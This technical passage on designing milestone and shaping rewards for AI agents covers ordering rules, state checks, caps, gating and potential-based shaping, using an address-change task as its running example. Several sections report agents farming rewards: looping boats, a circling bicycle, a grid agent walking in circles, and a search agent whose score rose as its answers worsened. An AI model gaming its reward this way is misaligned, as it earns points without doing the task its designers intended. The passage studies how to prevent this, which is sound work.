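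However, the test used the same measure as the reward. It shows that the model became better at predicting the annotator's next action, but the model may not have completed more tasks. The study also did not compare action matching with a reward for reaching the goal. The phone-app experiment described earlier made that comparison, and the agent that had to match a recording learned much less.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to problems that are otherwise too hard for a model to learn from. The method divides an expert's solution into N steps and makes N − 1 training examples. Each one contains the problem and the expert's steps so far, and the model has to produce the next step. The reward depends on how similar that step is to the expert's. The model's reasoning before the step doesn't affect the score, so it can reason in its own way.

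This design reduces the usual harm of action matching. Each example already contains the expert's earlier steps, so the expert's next step is a more natural continuation than it would be if the agent had chosen the earlier steps itself. A model that never solves the whole problem still gets useful feedback at each step. But the method can't reward an approach better than the expert's, so it seems best suited to early training, before the agent can succeed without help.

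### How state checks go wrong

A checker may not be able to see all of the relevant state. LlamaTouch relies on Android's description of the screen, which it can't read for some apps that display web pages inside them. In the address task, the order system might record the notice as sent even if the email bounced, so checking that record wouldn't establish that the customer received the notice. A test copy with a simulated mailbox would allow a direct check.

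Other states don't last, so if the program checks the page only at the end, run A may no longer have the orders page open, and m1 fails even though the agent met it. The opposite error, passing a run that should fail, is more serious. Suppose an agent saves the wrong address, notices, and saves the right one. The final state is correct, but the warehouse may have printed a label with the wrong address before the correction. A final-state check can't detect this, so the program needs a log of every change. Gaia2 keeps such a log and also uses it to check timing, such as whether the agent waited three minutes for a reply before ordering a cab.

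An agent can also reach a state by accident. One that opens every order in turn will eventually open order 1042 and meet m3. If the test data already contain the new address, an agent that does nothing meets m4. A check should therefore compare the current state with the state at the start of the run. Running the milestone list on an agent that does nothing and on one that clicks at random also helps, because any milestone that either of them often meets is an easy way to collect reward.

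### Choosing a check

The choice depends on why the milestone is on the list:

| Purpose of the milestone | Check to use |
|---|---|
| A result the task must produce | State, compared with its value at the start |
| Records the task must leave alone | State, comparing everything else before and after |
| A step the owner requires for its own sake | Action, accepting every call that serves the purpose |
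| Something the owner forbids | Action, including attempts that fail |
| Information the agent had to find | The agent's answer, not the lookup |
| A sign of progress towards the goal | State, with a smaller reward than for a result |

In the address task, the program should read the saved address and the customer's mailbox, and confirm that no other order changed. If the shop requires an identity check, the program should look for it in the action log. Opening the right order can earn a little credit, however the agent reached it.

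If the designer can't read the state, a list of accepted actions is the next best option, and several people should review it. If both kinds of check are available, it's worth running them on the pool of successful runs from the audit. The runs where they disagree are worth reading first, because each one involves either a valid route that the action check rejects or a fault that the state check misses.

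## Deciding whether the order of milestones counts

Besides checking whether a run has met each milestone, the reward program needs a rule for runs that meet the milestones in a different order from the recording. Run B of the address task notified the customer before it saved the new address. Depending on the rule, the run earns credit for one, three or four of the five milestones.

### Four rules for the same run

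The rules below use state checks and count a milestone when its condition first becomes true. Run B therefore meets m1 (orders page open), m3 (order 1042 open), m5 (the customer has the notice) and m4 (new address saved), in that order. It never meets m2 because it didn't filter the list.

- A next-milestone pointer waits for one milestone at a time and gives credit only for that one. After m1 it waits for m2, which never comes, so run B scores 1. The phone-app system that Zheng and colleagues built uses such a pointer.
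- The longest common subsequence is the longest series of milestones that the run meets in the listed order, ignoring gaps. For run B, it consists of m1, m3 and either m4 or m5, so the score is 3.
- An unordered set gives credit for every milestone the run meets, whenever it meets it. Run B scores 4.
- A partial order is a set of constraints of the form "this milestone before that one". A milestone earns no credit if the run meets it before another milestone that a constraint puts ahead of it. With no constraints, run B scores 4, as it does under the unordered set. With a constraint for each of the ten pairs, it scores 1 again.

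| Run | Result | Next-milestone pointer | Longest common subsequence | Unordered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | Succeeds | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | Succeeds | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | Fails | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The ordering rule makes a large difference to run B but doesn't fix the problem with run C, which scores below the failed run D in every column. Suppose again that success earns 1 and each milestone one-fifth. Under the pointer, B's reward equals the group average and C's is 0.2 below it. Under the unordered set, B's reward is 0.35 above the average, but C's is still 0.05 below. C falls short because the list contains habits (m1 to m3), which no ordering rule can correct. If the designer keeps only m4 and m5, the unordered set gives A, B and C equal credit, while the pointer still denies B credit for one milestone.

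### When the order is part of the task

Run B is valid because the notice contains only a link to the order. If the notice instead quoted the address on file at the moment of sending, Run B would fail the task by telling the customer that the parcel is going to the old address. The agent would then have to save the new address before notifying the customer.

The recording fixes the order of all ten pairs of milestones, but only one of those orderings, m4 before m5, matters for the task. The others come from the employee's habits or the layout of the pages, which, for example, requires opening an order before editing it. The reward doesn't need to enforce a sequence that the pages already enforce, and an agent with another tool can bypass that sequence, as in run C.

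A partial order with the single constraint "m4 before m5" encodes exactly this. Of the 120 possible sequences of five milestones, the recording allows one and the constraint allows 60. Run A still scores 5 and run C still scores 2, but run B drops from 4 to 3 because its early notice no longer counts. The outcome check needs a matching change, because it currently tests only whether the notice went out, and run B would become a lucky pass.

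The designer can often avoid an ordering rule by checking the result more closely. If m5 becomes "the customer has a notice that quotes the new address", run B fails m5 without any ordering rule. The new m5 also accepts a run that sends the wrong address, saves the right one and then sends a correction, while an ordering rule would lower that run's score. The shop has to decide whether a corrected mistake is acceptable.

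A program that enforces order must record when each condition first became true, because a condition such as "the customer has the notice" stays true after the notice has gone out. If the program only checked whether m5 held at some point after m4, run B would pass even though the agent did things in the wrong order.

To find the real constraints, the designer can reverse each pair of milestones in a test copy of the environment and see whether the result is still acceptable. One valid run in the audit pool with the reverse order also disproves a constraint. Agreement among runs on an order is weaker evidence that the order is required, as it is for single milestones, because most agents will probably work through a page from top to bottom.

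Some evidence supports starting with no constraints on order. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. The analysis covers 488 cases in which a model succeeded in some attempts at a task and failed in others. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. The overlap with this set, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.060 higher for a model's successful runs than for its failed runs. Measures that accounted for the order of tool calls gave similar but statistically weaker results.

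So knowing the order added little to knowing which tools the agent had used. Lee suggests that runs of the same model vary too little in sequence for measures of order to work well, which is a reason not to read much into their weak results. An average over many tasks can also hide a few pairs of steps whose order is critical. Requiring the set of common tools is no better, since in about 40% of cases the successful runs were no closer to that set than the failed ones.

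### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building and testing agents. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines three ways to compare an agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls:

- EXACT requires the same calls in the same order, with none missing and none added.
- IN_ORDER requires all the expected calls in the listed order but allows other calls in between.
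- ANY_ORDER requires all the expected calls in any order and also allows others.

Each request to the agent scores 1 or 0, and the program averages these scores. If the expected list contains all five actions from the recording, runs B and C score 0 under every option, because neither made the call that filters the list. ANY_ORDER relaxes the order of the list but still requires everything on it. A designer who lists only the calls that save the address and send the notice gets more useful results:

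| Run | EXACT | IN_ORDER | ANY_ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ANY_ORDER suits the notice with a link, and IN_ORDER suits the notice that quotes the address. Run C still fails because it replaced both calls with one command. No ordering option fixes this, since the problem comes from checking actions.

EXACT is the default, so a developer who sets only a passing score gets the strictest option. Among other uses, ADK recommends tool-call matching for regression testing, where any difference matters because the developer wants to know whether an update has changed the agent's behaviour. Used as a reward, EXACT would penalize even run A for opening a page.

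Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* offers the same three options and adds two that give partial credit and ignore order. Recall is the share of the expected calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that were expected. Run B made three of the five expected calls and two others, so its recall and precision are both 0.6.

LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, has a strict mode and an unordered mode. It recommends the strict mode when, for example, the agent must look up a policy before it authorizes an action. That requirement is reasonable, but the strict mode enforces it by fixing the order of every call in the run, not just those two.

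A single list also can't require A before B and C before D without imposing an order between the two pairs. ADK avoids this with a separate criterion, in which the developer writes yes-or-no statements and a language model judges the run against each one. One of its examples requires the agent to call the geocoding tool, which turns a place name into coordinates, before the weather tool. Several such statements together define a partial order. A short program could check them more reliably than a language model, since the log already contains the names and times of the calls.

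*Cutscene Agent* (2026) describes such a program. The agent builds cutscenes, the short films inside video games, by calling tools that depend on one another. The developers represent the dependencies as a graph and score each run by

compliance = 1 − v / e

where e is the number of constraints that apply to the run and v is the number it breaks. They take the constraints from the tools' technical specifications, so they need no recorded solution. If the notice quotes the address, runs A and C of the address task score 1 and run B scores 0. For run D no constraint applies, so a designer would need a separate rule.

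But specifications contain only technical dependencies. The tool that sends the notice works whether or not the agent has changed the address, so its specification wouldn't say which must happen first. Someone who knows what the notice is for has to add that constraint.

### ToolSandbox's graph of milestones

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, combine milestones and ordering constraints in one score. Their benchmark, built at Apple, has 1,032 scenarios in which an agent uses up to 34 tools for things like contacts, reminders and phone settings, while a language model plays the user. In one scenario the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

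1. The settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Four milestones can occur in 24 orders, and these constraints allow two of them. The program tries to match each milestone to a moment in the run. It considers only sets of matches that respect the constraints and keeps the set with the highest average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

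ToolSandbox also defines "minefields", or forbidden events. The score of a run is

score = average milestone match × (1 if no forbidden event occurred, otherwise 0)

In one scenario, the agent has no tool that gives the current time, so it would have to guess a value to call the tool that calculates time differences. GPT-4 made the call anyway and scored 0. Forbidden events such as this call work like prohibitions set by the task's owner. They need no position in the sequence because the agent must never cause them.

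The method still depends on well-chosen milestones. Milestone 2 requires the agent to search the contacts, so an agent that found the number in an old message would lose credit even though its route was valid. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing the milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations. One expert wrote each scenario, another tried to complete it in the agent's place, and the team then tested it with several models at least four times.

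An average over milestones measures progress, and applying a success threshold to it doesn't check the outcome. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if the score is above 0.55. With that threshold and no ordering constraints, run D of the address task would score 0.6 and count as a success, while run C would score 0.4 and count as a failure.

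### CORE's automaton of acceptable paths

A designer can also describe the acceptable paths directly, to accept different methods as well as different orders. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) represents each task as an automaton, a set of states together with the actions that lead from one state to another. If the automaton defines no transition for an action in the current state, the program records the action as harmful and stays in the same state. A bank transfer that would be correct after authorization can therefore be recorded as harmful if the agent makes it earlier.

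The program removes actions that change nothing, such as looking up a record, and compares the rest with every acceptable path. The run's score is its best match, calculated as

path correctness = 1 − 2L / (a + b + L)

where a and b are the lengths of the two sequences and L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

If the notice quotes the address, the acceptable path is "save, notify". Run B did "notify, save", so L is 2 and its path correctness is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. CORE's order-aware score averages this figure with a measure of how many pairs of shared actions are in the right order. That measure is 0 for run B, so the average is about 0.17. If the notice contains only a link, the designer adds "notify, save" as a second acceptable path, and run B scores 1 on both measures.

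A high similarity score can hide a serious omission, though. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controlling a robot arm failed to open the gripper before picking up a box. The run still had a path correctness of 0.83 and an order-aware score of 0.92, because the other five steps matched. CORE's separate count of harmful calls did flag the run. A designer who needs a specific step at a specific point should therefore test for it directly.

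Michelakis and colleagues tested eight small models in simulated settings such as a farm, a bank and an office. Every run in the legal compliance and web browsing tasks passed a check of the final state, but average path correctness was only 0.41 for compliance and 0.45 for browsing. The researchers attribute the gaps to skipped preconditions and meandering routes. That explanation is convincing for compliance, where one agent enforced a policy without first checking that it was in the terms of service. For browsing, some of the gap may come from valid routes missing from the automaton, and the averages don't distinguish those from faulty routes.

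The main risk is leaving out valid routes, because the number of paths grows so quickly with the number of steps. Five independent steps can occur in 120 orders, but a partial order with no constraints allows all of them. *Beyond the Final Answer* presents a way to evaluate agents without reference routes, on the grounds that annotating every valid route is prohibitively expensive.

*DetourBench* raises a related objection to CORE's efficiency measure. The measure takes the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the run and divides its length by the run's length. The path used for comparison therefore changes with the run, and a run shorter than every acceptable path has no score. If the designer had listed only "save, notify" and "notify, save", run C would have no efficiency score, although its single command was the shortest route.

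### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards during training. It changes state when an event occurs, such as the agent picking up wood, and gives the reward assigned to that change. The learning algorithm uses both the machine's state and the agent's surroundings, so the agent can learn to behave differently in different phases of a task. A milestone list with a next-milestone pointer is a simple reward machine whose states form a single line.

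Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, studied how much freedom such a machine should allow. They used CraftWorld, a grid game modelled on Minecraft. In one task, the agent has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. Three kinds of plan are possible:

- A sequential plan fixes every step, for example wood, iron, factory.
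- A partial-order plan fixes only the necessary order. The agent collects wood and iron in either order, then goes to the factory.
- The set of all partial-order plans allows both kinds of bridge and both orders for each, which makes four sequences.

Earlier planning-based methods built the machine from a single plan. Varricchione and colleagues report that Illanes and colleagues (2019) found partial-order plans better than sequential ones, and attributed this to partial-order plans allowing more ways to complete the task.

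Varricchione and colleagues call a machine built from all the plans maximally permissive, and prove a theorem about it. Let V be the expected reward of the best behaviour an agent can learn with a given machine. From every starting position,

V(all plans) ≥ V(one partial-order plan) ≥ V(one sequential plan)

A more permissive machine allows everything a stricter one does, so the agent can always do at least as well with it. The second inequality holds only if the sequential plan is one of the orders that the partial-order plan allows, which is the case the proof covers. Without that condition, an agent next to the grass may well do better with a fixed sequence for the rope bridge than with a flexible plan for the iron one.

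The theorem is also limited because the all-plans machine leads to the fastest solution only if the game's description includes the events that solution passes through. If the description leaves out grass, the machine can't detect a rope bridge, just as a milestone list based on pages can't detect run C's command in the address task.

In the experiments, the agents trained on building a bridge and on two harder tasks, which were collecting gold and collecting either gold or a gem. Each task had ten maps, and each agent trained for 10 million steps. The machines gave no reward for individual milestones. The agent lost one point for every step until it finished, so a higher score meant a faster solution.

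In all three tasks, the agents with the permissive machine scored higher than the typical agent with a single partial-order plan, which scored higher than the typical agent with a sequential plan. The paper illustrates the difference with one map for the gold-or-gem task. The agent with the permissive machine took 60 steps, and so did the agent whose single plan was to fetch the gem. An agent with a plan to reach the gold by rope bridge took 63 steps, and one with a plan to reach it by iron bridge couldn't complete the task after training.

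A single plan therefore added no extra steps if it happened to be the right one for the map, and three if it was nearly right. The disastrous result came from a plan that didn't suit the starting point. An annotator who records one solution can't know how well it will suit other starting points.

The agents with the permissive machine learned more slowly in every task, especially the gold-or-gem task. Varricchione and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quality of the final solution and the amount of training. These agents learned from scratch by Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method. A language model has already learned many ways to do office work, so extra freedom might slow it less, but this experiment can't show that.

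### What an unordered list gives up

If the order of milestones doesn't count, an agent can complete the easy ones and skip the hard ones. Suppose the list contains only m4 and m5, and the notice contains a link to the order. Sending the notice takes one click, while changing the address means finding the right order and typing the new address. An agent that sends the notice and stops earns half the milestone credit, and the customer receives a link to an unchanged order.

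The constraint "m4 before m5" would prevent this, but it would also penalize run B, which is valid when the notice contains a link. A better remedy is to withhold credit for m5 until m4 is also true, whichever came first. The agent then gets no credit for an early notice alone, and in run B it gets credit for both milestones when it saves the address. The drawback is that an agent that manages only the notice gets no feedback for it.

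Scoring milestones as an unordered set also ignores real dependencies. An agent can get full credit for sending a notice that quotes the old address, or for authenticating a customer after paying the refund. To fix this, the grader can require an order for that pair of milestones alone, or check the content of the result where it depends on the order.

Agents do call tools in the wrong order. In ToolSandbox's scenarios with hidden dependencies between tools, GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100 and Claude 3 Opus 75, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 83 and 85. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models often issued dependent calls at the same time, such as turning on cellular service and sending a message. These models are now long out of date, but the example shows that an ordering constraint is unnecessary when the environment rejects a premature call, because the agent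 can see its mistake and try again. A constraint is more useful when the call succeeds in the wrong order without any error, as the notice does.

An agent can also meet a milestone and then undo it. Suppose it saves the new address, returns to an older browser tab that still shows the old one, and saves that form too. If the program credits m4 when it first becomes true, the run keeps the credit although the parcel will go to the old address. The program should therefore check results such as m4 again at the end, but not signs of progress such as m1, which don't have to last. Crediting each milestone only once also stops an agent from gaining more credit by repeatedly saving and reverting the same address.

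Sometimes a condition has to hold from one step until a later one. Planning programs represent this as a causal link, which records that one step produces a condition that a later step needs. In the algorithm that Varricchione and colleagues use, any step that would make the condition false has to come before the first of these steps or after the second. For example, if the notice quotes the address, the new address has to stay in place from when the agent saves it until the notice goes out. ToolSandbox can test for this with a guardrail check, which looks for changes to a chosen database between two milestones.

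An unordered set of milestones, like a final-state check, misses a mistake that the agent later corrects. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money to the wrong account and then reverses the transfer. A network failure between the two calls would have left the money there, so the designer should list the wrong transfer as a forbidden event.

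## Setting rewards so that finishing pays more than passing checkpoints

Suppose the address task gives the agent a reward of 0.2 each time it opens order 1042. Opening and closing the order takes two steps, so an agent that does nothing else for 30 steps earns 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. Run A, which collects each of the five milestones once and finishes the task, earns 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.0. Collecting rewards repeatedly without getting closer to the goal is called farming, and here it earns more than finishing the task if the step limit exceeds 20. If the two runs form a group, their average reward is 2.5, so GRPO gives run A a negative advantage.

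The highest-reward run farms the checkpoint and still finishes the task. The agent opens the order, closes and reopens it 12 times, then saves the address and notifies the customer, for a total reward of 4.4 in 29 steps. This run passes the outcome check, so the success rate doesn't reveal the problem. The problem shows up only in the length of the runs, or when an agent farms for so long that it hits the step limit.

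### Agents that farmed their rewards

In the classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

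Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the two together earn 1. With no step limit and no discounting, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

The second well-known case is closer to a milestone list, because the rewards lay along the route to the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course instead of for progress around it. The designers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught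 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. One remedy OpenAI proposed was to have the agent imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish. That would stop the circling, but the agent could also pick up the players' habits.

Rewards written by a language model can have the same fault. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward programs for small agents that learn from scratch in grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but succeeding about 5% of the time.

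Shaping can help a lot on DoorKey. On the larger version, agents with no added reward succeeded 2.3% of the time, while agents with a reward written and tuned by people succeeded every time. But on FourRooms, where the agent only has to find a goal square in another room, agents with no added reward did best, at 27.2%. The hand-written reward reached 17.7%, and the two kinds of generated reward reached 19.9% and 23.3%. The gap between 27.2% and 23.3% is within the variation between training runs, but the result makes sense because FourRooms has no natural milestones like DoorKey's key and door, which leaves little to reward along the way except movement.

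Wang, Tang and colleagues also tested an automatic warning. If the average reward in a short trial exceeded 0.5 while fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, their program warned the language model that the agent might be farming, and the model rewrote the reward. When they switched the warning off, success on a harder task called KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and they concluded that the warning had raised false alarms.

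The evidence for that conclusion is thin, since each figure comes from three training runs. When the researchers removed a different warning that could never have fired in trials that short, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%, so chance alone can evidently produce differences this large.

False alarms are still likely with such a rule. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, also has a high reward and a low success rate. So does an agent that keeps producing run D of the address task. A more specific sign is how many times one run collects the same reward. An agent needs to open order 1042 once or twice, so a run that opens it 13 times is worth reading.

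### A language-model agent whose score rose as its answers got worse

Language-model agents can go wrong in a similar way without any loop. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages, and separate penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

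The agent could earn the supporting parts of the reward even when its answer was wrong. By step 1,000 of training, its score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. Training collapsed around step 1,300. Verma suspected that the model was running out of room for its answers and doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again.

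This is one practitioner's log, and the extra rewards were for good search habits, not milestones. The structure is still the same as with a milestone reward, because the rewards are added together and an agent can make up for a missing result with points from elsewhere. BEACON also did badly without its whole-run advantage.

Verma tried dropping the extra rewards, but an agent trained on F1 alone began to spam the search tool, and its training collapsed by about step 600.

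### Limiting what checkpoints can earn

The simplest way to stop an agent from farming a milestone for repeated rewards is to reward each milestone only once per run. This has few drawbacks, but a task that legitimately repeats a step, such as changing the address on five orders, needs a separate milestone for each order.

Rewarding each milestone only once stops the loops but leaves two other problems. With a long list, an unfinished run can still earn more than a finished one. If a list has 20 milestones worth 0.2 each, a run that collects 15 of them and fails gets 3.0, while a short valid route that meets none of them gets 1 for finishing. Finished runs that follow the list also still earn more than finished runs that don't.

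A cap solves the first of these problems. If all the milestones together pay less than the reward for success, no failed run can outscore a successful one. *ELLA* works out how small each payment has to be when the learning method also discounts later rewards. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, trained agents in a grid world to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", with a bonus for simpler steps such as going to the red ball. Their condition is

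λ < γ^H × r / n

where λ is the bonus, H is the maximum number of steps, r is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, n is the number of different bonuses available and γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies rewards once for each step of delay. The right-hand side is the least that a success can be worth, shared out among all the bonuses a failed run might collect.

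This guarantee can require very small bonuses. One of their tasks has 128 steps and 36 possible bonuses, and success at the last step earns 2. With a discount of 0.99, the formula allows about 0.015 per bonus, while a quick success earns nearly 20. The researchers therefore suggest using knowledge of the task to loosen the limit, such as how many steps a good agent needs or how many of the bonuses a run could collect.

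In the address task, a cap helps run C only a little. The table shows each run's reward under five rules, with milestones counted in sequence and rewarded once each. The last column is run C's reward minus the group average.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | C's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, 0.2 per milestone | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1 for success, 0.1 per milestone | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.025 |
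| 1 for success; 0.1 per milestone if the run fails | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.175 |
| 1 for success; 0.2 per milestone if it succeeds | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1 for success only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.25 |

Halving the milestone rewards makes C's advantage barely positive, and only because the failed run D lowers the average. In a group that is half A and half C, the average is 1.25 and C's advantage is −0.25.

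Under GRPO, shrinking the milestone rewards further doesn't help when every run in the group succeeds, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. With 0.1 per milestone, the rewards are 1.5 and 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.25. With 0.01 per milestone, the rewards are 1.05 and 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.025. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the smaller milestone rewards push the agent towards the annotated route just as strongly. Leaving out the division avoids this.

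A designer might reserve half the points for completion and split the other half among the milestones. The four runs then score 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. These are half the rewards in the first row of the table, so GRPO computes the same advantages as before. The rule guarantees that a finished run scores higher than an unfinished one, which is useful in a benchmark, but as a training reward it still discourages run C.

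### Partial credit for failed runs only

The reward in the third row of the table treats all valid routes alike. A successful run earns 1 whichever route it took, and only failed runs earn milestone credit, so A, B and C all have an advantage of +0.175. If every run in a group succeeds, every advantage is zero, so the agent isn't pushed towards the recording. When a whole group fails, milestone credit still gives higher rewards to the runs that got further.

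Mirchandani and colleagues reach the same result by paying bonuses during the run and taking them back at the end if the run succeeds. A bonus λ at step t of a run with N steps leads to a deduction of γ^(t−N) × λ at the final step. The deduction is slightly larger than the bonus to offset its heavier discounting, so the two cancel exactly and a successful run has the same total as it would without shaping. The researchers considered deducting the bonuses from failed runs as well, but then every failed run would total zero and the agent would lose the guidance the bonuses were meant to give.

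Like the methods in the section on landmarks, *ELLA* looks for steps that all the successful runs of a task share, and it gives the agent a bonus for completing them. Agents trained this way learned faster than agents with no reward shaping on most of six sets of tasks. There was no gain on a set where the simpler steps were about as hard as the task itself, and only a slight gain on one where the instructions were so varied that the agent seldom saw the same one twice.

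When only failed runs earn milestone credit, the bias toward the annotated route remains among those runs. Suppose an agent tries run C's command but mistypes the order number. It meets no milestone and earns 0, while run D earns 0.3 for opening three pages. If a group contains two runs of each kind, GRPO gives D an advantage of +1 and the mistyped command −1, although changing one character would have made the command succeed. The agent is therefore most likely to learn the annotated route early in training, before any of its runs succeed. Keeping only landmarks on the list reduces this effect but gives the agent less feedback.

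The rule also removes any reward for good conduct in successful runs. If the shop requires an identity check, a successful run that skips it earns the same reward of 1 as one that does it. The designer has to include the check in the definition of success or penalize runs that skip it.

### Gating and decay

Gating is the reverse arrangement, in which extra rewards count only if the final result is right. Verma adopted it after the search agent's collapse. In the new formula

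reward = f + f × σ(f) × e

f is the F1 score of the answer, e is the sum of the other four parts, and σ here is the logistic function, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. The factor f × σ(f) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an answer with an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect one. The agent can no longer earn points for supporting a wrong answer well. Verma reports that the farming stopped, and that a version without the gate kept running but got worse. Verma preferred a smooth gate to a strict yes or no because an answer that is nearly right still gives the agent some signal.

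A gate is unsuitable for milestones that only mark progress, as the fourth row of the table shows. It rewards the runs that need no help and gives run D nothing. It also restores the preference for A over C. Verma notes that a gate also fails when almost no answer is right, since every extra reward is then close to zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Verma suggests first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

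A gate makes more sense for steps that the task's owner requires for their own sake, such as the identity check, because the owner wants both the check and the result. Penalties should stay outside the gate. In Verma's formula, a wrong answer after 20 pointless searches gets the same reward as a wrong answer after one. If the address task worked the same way, an agent that failed to save the address would not be penalized for opening other customers' orders.

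The designer can also let the milestone rewards decay, so that they guide the agent early in training and vanish once it can finish the task. This limits how long the milestones can distort the agent's choices but doesn't undo the distortion. In the simplified model from the section on audits, the agent had almost abandoned route C after three rounds. If the milestone rewards then disappeared, A, B and C would all earn 1, and nothing would push the agent back towards C. The designer also has to choose the schedule, and if the rewards fade before the agent can succeed, it gets no feedback. With GRPO, a gradual decay has little effect in groups where every run has the same outcome, because dividing by σ scales the differences back up until the weight reaches exactly zero.

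### Rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping has a stronger guarantee than any of these rules. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add a certain kind of reward without changing the best policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most in the long run. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

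F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount that the learning method uses. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel. Discounting each one for the step at which it arrives gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

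total = γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the address task, let Φ = k/5, where k is the number of milestones that currently hold, and suppose the order opens in a panel over the filtered list. Opening the order raises k from 2 to 3 and Φ from 0.4 to 0.6. With γ = 0.99, opening it gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194, and closing it gives 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.204. One cycle therefore gives about −0.01, compared with 0.2 under the ordinary reward. In Klassen's row of positions, the same method changes the total reward for a step forward and back from 1 to −2, which is just the penalty for the two steps.

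To show that the best policy survives, Klassen starts from the value Q(s, a), which is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the original reward, E is the average over what might happen next, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

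Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

With R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the new reward, Q − Φ satisfies the same Bellman optimality equation in the shaped task as Q does in the original, so it is the best achievable value there. Subtracting Φ(s) cannot change which action is best, because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward that depends on the agent's moves can make a worse policy score best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how that environment behaves.

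### What has to happen when a run ends

The cancellation leaves γ^T × Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the last state. If this isn't zero, the agent is rewarded for where it stops. Run D would keep about 0.58 for stopping with the order open, and the shaping would become an ordinary milestone reward again. The designer therefore sets the potential of every final state to zero, including when the step limit ends the run. Run D then receives 0.198, 0.196 and 0.194 for its three steps of progress and −0.6 when it stops. The discounted total is exactly zero.

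This is a problem for GRPO, which uses only a run's total reward. If every failed run totals zero, GRPO learns no more from them than it would without shaping. The method is useful only with a learning algorithm that credits individual steps or segments, so that the agent earns some reward for opening the right order even if it later makes a mistake.

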